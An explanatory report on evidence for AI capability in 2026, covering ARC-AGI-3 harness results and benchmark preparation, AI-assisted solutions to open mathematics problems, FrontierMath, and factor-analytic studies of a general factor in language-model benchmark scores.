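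News coverage often confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Better memory cannot account for the whole improvement from Sol to Astra, because Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, even on the easier public games.

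Hand-built harnesses raise a different problem because they can contain their designers' ideas about how to play. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model's score on bp35 stayed at 0%.

ARC Prize cites this contrast as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The first result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and control a game well enough to win. But the paper names three games as targets, and neither tr87 nor bp35 is among them, so the harness seems to have helped with one new game and failed on another. Difficulty may also explain part of the contrast, since six of 12 people completed tr87 and only two of 14 completed bp35.

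### Whether Astra adapted or had practised on similar games

The best evidence for adaptation is that Astra completed private games efficiently. It could not have won them by recalling the public games, because the mechanics mostly differ, and random exploration would have taken far more actions. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

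Astra's notes also suggest that it figured out how individual games worked. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps of a plan. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, a second when the game introduced combat and a third for moving patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

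These examples are weaker evidence than the scores because they all come from public games. ARC Prize had released those games months before Astra, so the games or discussions of them could have been in its training data. The notation may still be new, but it doesn't show how Astra handled a private game. The private scores are reliable only if the semi-private games had not leaked, and nothing suggests that they had.

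A laboratory could also have prepared a model for the private games without access to them, by generating thousands of games in the same format, with different rules, and training the model to explore them. ARC-AGI-3's format became public in March, and games suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether the player has won. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems made specially for the benchmark from its official results, but it cannot inspect the training data of a commercial model.

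Some evidence of such preparation comes from Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

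Opus 5 must have inferred the hidden rules from the opening screen and its knowledge of similar games, because it had not yet made any moves whose effects it could learn from. Ning considers the results consistent with training on this genre, but one cannot tell from Witness what Anthropic trained on. The results also do not apply directly to Astra, which scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3.

The competition provides further evidence that preparation can help on hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 points ahead of the second-placed team. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition, which had three hidden games, scored 12.58%. These entrants designed their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so a system prepared for the format can score high on private games. Their systems still had to work out each game's rules during the test, and the result does not show how much of the score came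 from preparation.

OpenAI did not disclose enough to settle the matter. Its launch announcement attributes Astra to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is compatible with either explanation. ARC Prize's analysis does not discuss the training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, complained that little was known about how the system works. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed its ability to build symbolic models of unfamiliar games but said the key unknown was how robust that ability is.

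The two explanations are also compatible. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, training on enough different tasks produced a rule that worked for new ones. Practice on thousands of varied games might similarly teach a model a general way to explore games, which it would then use to adapt to each private one. That would be a real ability, but it might not extend to an unfamiliar office program or laboratory instrument. The results on private games support adaptation within this format, but are much weaker evidence of adaptation outside it.

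### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of tasks, and its games have fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation. Much of the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

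When the benchmark appeared, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra's result led him to expect AGI sooner, and that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. In January, he and his colleagues had said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations were still science fiction.

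ARC Prize had also said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet stated its broader criterion in December 2024, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The Foundation is therefore developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says its tasks will require a model to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

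## Unsolved problems as test items

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics cannot be recalling the answer, because no solution is known. By contrast, the designers of a private game know how to win it before any model plays.

A model that solves an open problem may still be recalling the method. Suppose nobody had worked out how many goats a farmer has, but a manual for garages explained how to find the number of cars from the number of wheels. A model that applied the manual's method to goats would have solved an open problem, but its only contribution would be noticing that the method fits. Another open problem might need a method that appears nowhere in the literature.

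### Whether a problem was really open

Some problems listed as open have already been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that the site has separate categories for results that were already known and for problems that were stated incorrectly. Such errors are less likely with famous problems, because so many specialists follow them.

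A model's use of unpublished work is harder to rule out. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher then suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University raised the same question about hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, since OpenAI released an account of the model's reasoning for only ten of those results.

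### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, each point away from the edges has four others at that distance, so there are about 2n pairs.

A finer grid does better. Suppose one unit equals five grid steps. Each point then has partners five steps away along a row or column, and also three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives 12 partners and about 6n pairs. With a unit of √325 steps, each point has 24 partners. If we choose the best distance for each size of grid, the number of pairs is about

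n^(1 + c ÷ log log n)

where c is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, so the exponent sinks very slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limit, and mathematicians generally came to believe that grids were essentially the best possible.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. It found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by what OpenAI calls a polynomial improvement. These arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, so the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows. Williams reports in *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* that OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

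The model's main tools came from algebraic number theory. Value the Markets' *AI Breakthrough in Mathematics* names infinite class field towers and the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. Such tools apply to grids because a grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number of other points at a given distance from it then depends on how whole numbers factor in this system. Algebraic number theory also studies many larger systems of this kind. A class field tower is a sequence of them, each built on the one before, and Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some of these towers are infinite.

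The theorem was therefore more than 60 years old. Its use in a question about dots on a plane was new, and so was the discovery that the accepted answer was wrong. A model that only repeated the consensus in its training data would have tried to prove the conjecture. According to The Decoder, mathematicians reused the technique within a week, so they evidently learned something from it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

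The second case produced a single formula instead of a method. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), which recovers the original numbers.

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, describes how much the map stretches space near each point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. Wherever it is not zero, the map is locally invertible, so it sends nearby points to different points. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao states the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse for the whole space. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture since 1939,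 according to Fortune (2026).

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map can be extended to more variables by leaving the extra ones unchanged, so the conjecture is false in every dimension from three up. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

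Checking the map takes a few lines of code, but finding it was harder. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives the formula. The map's first polynomial begins with (1 + xy)³z, which contains the term x³y³z, of degree 7. Three variables allow 120 terms up to that degree, so three polynomials have 360 coefficients. Restricting each coefficient to −1, 0 or 1 would still leave 3³⁶⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁷², and would exclude this map, which has coefficients of 3 and 4. Tao judged it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force.

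The model must have narrowed the search somehow. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but they do not explain its coefficients. The model could also draw on decades of papers about what a counterexample would have to look like. It is therefore harder to tell which ideas were new here than in the unit distance proof, where specialists can name the theorem the model used.

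The answer itself was not in circulation. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source.

### Known techniques in new combinations

Two celebrated cases may not be typical. In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, from an internal model's work on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of the computation that ordinary subscribers can buy. Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI did not use swarms of 10,000 agents, as it had before, so the results are not explained by luck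 over an enormous number of attempts.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could not be further apart. The technique replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, Hannah Alpert had extended it in another, and the model used both papers. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and also mentioned a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them.

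If so, reusing a technique does not distinguish the model from a mathematician, but the model knows more techniques. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that many of the October papers joined ideas from distant branches, using more knowledge than any one person could have. As a hypothetical example, 50 techniques form 1,225 possible pairs, and 1,000 techniques form 499,500. Broad coverage then helps the model produce new results, but it still needs skill to choose which pairs to try.

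The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was also part borrowed and part new. Alpöge found it with Claude in November 2026 and described their work in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on an argument Stepanov had used for an easier version of the problem in a different number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function equals zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction. Alpöge chose the approach and found a simpler setting in which to try it. Claude proposed how long the chain should be and, by Alpöge's account, far outpaced him towards the end.

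Failures would reveal more about the models' limits than further successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so more than 3,600 remain without a published result. The company has not released data on which ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). With that list, specialists could check whether the solved problems were closer to known methods than the unsolved ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* found such a pattern in small models that write programs.

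A smaller test does include the failures. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research, and referees judged the answers. The mathematicians already had solutions, so these were not strictly open problems. According to Nature, there were three problems that no system from the four competing teams could solve. Johannes Schmitt, whose team at ETH Zurich came first, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea that the human solution used to close the last gap. That fits the coverage account, although three problems is a small sample and the test took place in June, before the models behind the autumn's results appeared. Schmitt's team had also prepared its system on 30 problems that other mathematicians sent in.

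### The December count and FrontierMath

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the pace by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

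The unit distance and Jacobian results both disproved a conjecture, but models do not seem to be good mainly at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can come from a clever search, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share for OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372, or 21%.

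Ranking problems by how often papers mention them favors those with the most published partial results, failed attempts and related techniques. This matters for the coverage account because the count then mostly reflects performance in the best-documented areas of mathematics, and much less in neglected ones.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for it, with answers that a program can check. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

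Somebody had to solve each FrontierMath problem before it could go into the test, so the answers could leak. Developers can also prepare a model by training it on similar questions. But the list of questions is fixed, so the score reflects failures as well as successes. The answers to open problems can't leak because nobody knows them, but developers choose which attempts to publish, so failures may go unreported.

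The FrontierMath scores and the solutions to open problems support each other as evidence. If the rise from 5% to 97.6% had come only from preparation for the benchmark, there would be no reason to expect a wave of these solutions at about the same time. Preparation may have raised the scores, but the models also became much better at mathematics that no one had set as a test.

### Whether coverage and checking are enough

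In January 2026, before any of these results, Chollet and colleagues proposed two conditions under which reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task without new scientific advances. The pretraining data must contain enough knowledge of the field, and the task must provide feedback that a program can verify. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's ICPC, a programming contest, as evidence. They also wrote that AI reasoning is tied to a model's knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

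Mathematics meets both conditions. It has centuries of written proofs, and programs such as Lean and Isabelle can check a formal proof line by line. The proposal would therefore predict the 2026 results, and Chollet and colleagues had expected models to produce new science in well-covered fields. But "reliably" is too strong for open problems, since OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the 4,000 it tried. The model used little computation per problem, so this rate doesn't show what it could do with more, but some problems are evidently much harder than others even when both conditions are met.

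These successes cannot show that coverage is necessary, because mathematics has no cases without coverage to compare them with. It is also unclear what would count as a lack of coverage. If having the Golod–Shafarevich theorem in the training data is enough to cover the unit distance problem, almost any solution will count as covered, since mathematicians build nearly every proof from earlier theorems. A stricter definition would require the training data to contain similar problems with similar solutions. By that definition, the unit distance proof went well beyond its coverage, because the literature treated the grid as the best arrangement.

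Better evidence would come from tasks that have either a large written record or automatic checks, but not both. Little has been written about the ARC-AGI-3 games or programming in Brainfuck, but a program can check the results, and the best models now do well on these tasks. However, GPT-5.4 solved most of the Brainfuck problems by way of Python, which its training covered densely, and a laboratory can generate thousands of practice games. The two conditions are therefore not independent, because developers can generate the missing training data when a program can check the results.

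### Tasks without an automatic check

Many tasks outside mathematics and programming have the opposite combination, a long written record but no automatic check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The agents fell short of a professional standard, but reviewers reject many human papers too, so the result doesn't show how far the agents are behind a typical researcher.

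In METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Philosophy has one of the longest written records of any subject, so a shortage of text is an unlikely explanation. In another task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models are trained on many papers about such tests, so lack of coverage does not readily explain this failure either.

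Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation. Andrej Karpathy, cited in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, argues that models improve most where a program can check the answers, because developers can then reward correct ones directly. Automatic checks also help after training. A model can make many attempts at a proof and keep one that passes, as in the pass@k experiments, but no such check exists for a philosophical argument. Both effects would produce a gap between the two kinds of task even if the training data covered them equally.

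Everyday research inside AI companies is another case where success is harder to define. The usual measure is a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Internal work depends on private code, unwritten habits and loosely defined goals, so the gap could come from thin coverage in the training data, a lack of clear checks for success, or both.

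Evidence from physics is mixed. Chollet and colleagues cite new results in quantum physics from a system in which one part proposed solutions and another verified them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece, mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without reaching a realistic quantum theory of gravity. No physicist has reached one either, so the failure is weak evidence about models in particular. The piece also notes that several theories can be consistent on paper and only a measurement can decide between them, which makes checking them slow and expensive.

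Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because some parts of the work have no automatic check while the written record stays the same. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Their work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising an argument until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some parts of the process. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience discusses compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements, and believes that current models would not have known how to ask the questions that led to it. This opinion about a discovery from the 2000s would be hard to test fairly, because every current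 model has been trained on text about compressed sensing.

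## The general factor in model scores

A model that scores above average on one benchmark usually scores above average on others, even though models are better at proving theorems than at judging philosophical arguments. Charles Spearman reported a similar pattern in people in 1904, when he found that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman proposed a single general ability, g, to explain it.

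In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They also cite studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. The pattern is well established, but researchers still disagree about its cause in both people and models.

### Correlations and principal components

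A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no such relationship and −1 when the line falls. Researchers arrange the correlations between several tests in a square table, the correlation matrix. Suppose a group of models takes five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
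|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to scores after equal practice. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. It usually begins by rescaling each test's scores to a variance of 1, so five tests have a total variance of 5. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance.

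The five tests in the example are interchangeable, so the best sum gives each the same weight, 1 ÷ √5. Its variance is the total of all 25 entries in the matrix divided by 5, or (5 + 20 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 4.2. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, so the first component accounts for 4.2 ÷ 5, or 84%, of the total variance. The other four have eigenvalues of 0.2 and account for 4% each.

For any number of tests p with the same correlation r between every pair, the first component's share is:

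share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in scores for two tests and 82% for 12. Two studies can therefore report different percentages even if their tests are equally correlated.

### How factor analysis differs

A principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including variation that belongs to only one test. An unusual answer format, for example, may lower some models' scores on one benchmark and no others. Factor analysis separates this variation from what the tests share:

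score = loading × factor + remainder

The general factor is a quantity that each model has to some degree and that can't be observed directly. A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the factor, and the remainder is the part of the score specific to that test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect sets every remainder to zero.

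In the example, one factor with a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on every test reproduces every correlation between tests, because the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The factor accounts for 80% of the variance, the square of the loading. The principal component accounts for 84% because it also includes a fifth of the 20% that is specific to single tests. Some studies count only the variance that tests share, and by that measure the factor accounts for 100%.

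Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than about 95% of the random ones.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) distinguishes two ways of fitting the factors. An exploratory analysis estimates every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests depend on which factor, then checks how well the data fit that structure.

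### Fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge

The general factor, g, explains about half of the variation in human test scores, and some of the rest also follows a pattern. The psychologist John Carroll surveyed many factor studies and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. A later version has about 16 broad abilities.

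Raymond Cattell proposed two of the best-known broad abilities, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A standard test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person has to work out the missing last pattern in a grid of nine. Crystallized knowledge is acquired knowledge and practised skill, which a vocabulary test can measure. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other, so both abilities fall under the general factor. Tests of fluid reasoning are often among those most strongly related to it.

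Whether a test measures fluid reasoning depends partly on who takes it. Someone who has solved thousands of Raven's puzzles draws on practised skill as well as reasoning, and the same may be true of a model.

### What studies of models found

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near copies, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, well above the average correlation between tests taken by people.

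The researchers expected to find these four abilities below a general factor, but a model with that structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. A single-factor model fitted poorly. The version that fitted acceptably had a general factor for all 12 tests, a second factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. Its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A set of questions on algebra and statistics had the highest loading, 0.96.

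The study found no separate factor for fluid reasoning, but its tests were unlikely to reveal one. It measured fluid reasoning with two sets of school mathematics problems and HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Ilić and Gignac themselves rated these measures as acceptable at best. Nine of the 12 tests also came from one benchmark, MMLU, so a shared question format could have strengthened the correlations.

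Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, and adapted three psychological tests to measure more specific abilities. For ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The image version of Raven's test correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles, for the six models with scores on both.

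This could mean that fluid reasoning in models is partly separate from the general factor, but the samples are tiny. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.57 to 0.68. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so the image version may partly measure visual perception.

A third analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used more varied benchmarks, including tests of video understanding, computer use and advanced mathematics. The first principal component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component, of borderline significance, gave positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as OSWorld, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath.

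The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI linked this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. A developer's choices can apparently affect the scores even when one dimension dominates, although the second component was weak.

Other studies found different numbers of factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 of the varied reasoning tasks in BBH, and parallel analysis supported five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance.

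In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether benchmarks of paid professional work and of agents measure something different from other benchmarks. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is above a threshold that random data would rarely exceed. Only one factor was kept, because the first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57.

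However, the discarded factors still contained some information. Zhu left out one of the four work and agent benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Parallel analysis can therefore support a single factor even when the scores contain smaller patterns that improve prediction.

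### Whether the general factor is weakening

Most of these studies pool models from different years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead divided models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using scores on MMLU, GSM8K, the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, and the Python exercises in HumanEval.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
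|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer explains that developers at first all used larger models and more data, which improved every skill together, and later began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In that period, the second component appeared to separate long reasoning from broad recall.

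The fall to 64% is weak evidence because it rests on four models. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would typically give the first component a share of about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and calls the second factor only suggestive. Newer models also scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. When all models score that high, small differences and errors determine the ranking, and correlations fall.

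The comparison between the two middle periods is somewhat better, with seven models in each. When Krakauer added the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. But a correlation of 0.9 measured on seven models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.99, so chance could explain this drop too. The drop also came before the reasoning models, so they cannot have caused it.

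One dimension still dominated model scores after reasoning models became common. In Zhu's analysis of a leaderboard from July 2026, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The benchmarks differed from the earlier ones, so this figure does not show whether the factor has weakened since 2023.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies' headline figures look like measurements of the same thing, but they differ in what they count.

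| Study | Models | Tests | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | General factor, all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Single factor, all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Largest of five factors, shared variance only |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First component, all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | First component, all variance |

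The choice of method can change the result as much as the choice of models. From the same leaderboard, Zhu got 79.4% with principal components and 74.5% with factor analysis, which counts only shared variance. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor analysis figure to 59.6%, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Including each model only once, instead of at several reasoning settings, raised the factor analysis figure to 90.2%. Removing the trend over time similarly lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%.

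The largest factor's share also depends on the scale of the scores. Benchmark scores run from 0% to 100%, but Federiakin explains that ordinary factor analysis assumes scores have no limits. A common remedy is to replace a score p with log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near both ends. A rise from 98% to 99% then counts for about 18 times as much as one from 50% to 51%. This kind of transformation reduced the largest factor's share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, but raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's.

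The share also depends on the mix of tests. Adding another mathematics test to a set of mathematics tests strengthens the first component, while adding a video test may weaken it. This may be one reason Epoch AI's share was only about half. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which could have changed the share in ways that are hard to predict.

Comparisons with people have further problems. The general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance in human scores, so a figure of 65.6% might suggest that models have a more general kind of ability. But human scores contain more chance error, because people get tired and cannot answer thousands of questions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such error, and low reliability weakens correlations:

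measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Ilić and Gignac's tests of language models had a median reliability of 0.97, while they estimate that human tests have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Raising the reliability of human tests from 0.78 to 0.97 would raise their average correlation from 0.48 to about 0.60 (0.48 × 0.97 ÷ 0.78), closing about half of the gap to the models' average of 0.73.

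The model tests were also less varied, and none covered spatial ability, for example. Verbal tests for people correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60 on average. The same correction raises that to roughly 0.7, close to the figure for models. The correction assumes a reliability of 0.78, and it would be smaller if the verbal tests are more reliable than that, as their publisher's manual suggests.

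The groups of models and people tested also differ. Ilić and Gignac's models ranged from about 100 million to more than 200 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that benchmark results agree more closely when models differ widely in size. A study that tested five-year-olds together with adults would also find very high correlations, because the adults would do better on every test. Psychologists usually avoid this by comparing people of similar age.

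## What the general factor does and does not show about ability

A general factor summarises how scores vary together, and very different causes can produce it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Three explanations from psychology have counterparts in models. Developers also work on many benchmarks at once, which is a fourth possible cause that does not apply to people.

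### Three explanations from human psychology

Spearman proposed that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. Later psychologists suggested that some people process information faster or have more efficient neurons. The counterpart in a model would be something that every task uses, such as a general skill at drawing inferences from the prompt. This skill might come from the model's transformer design or from its training in predicting text.

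The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate without any such resource. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests then share about 640 abilities, and their scores correlate at 640 ÷ 800, or 0.8. People who do well on every test have more of the small abilities. In a model, the small abilities might include understanding a long question and giving the answer in the required format, which nearly every benchmark needs.

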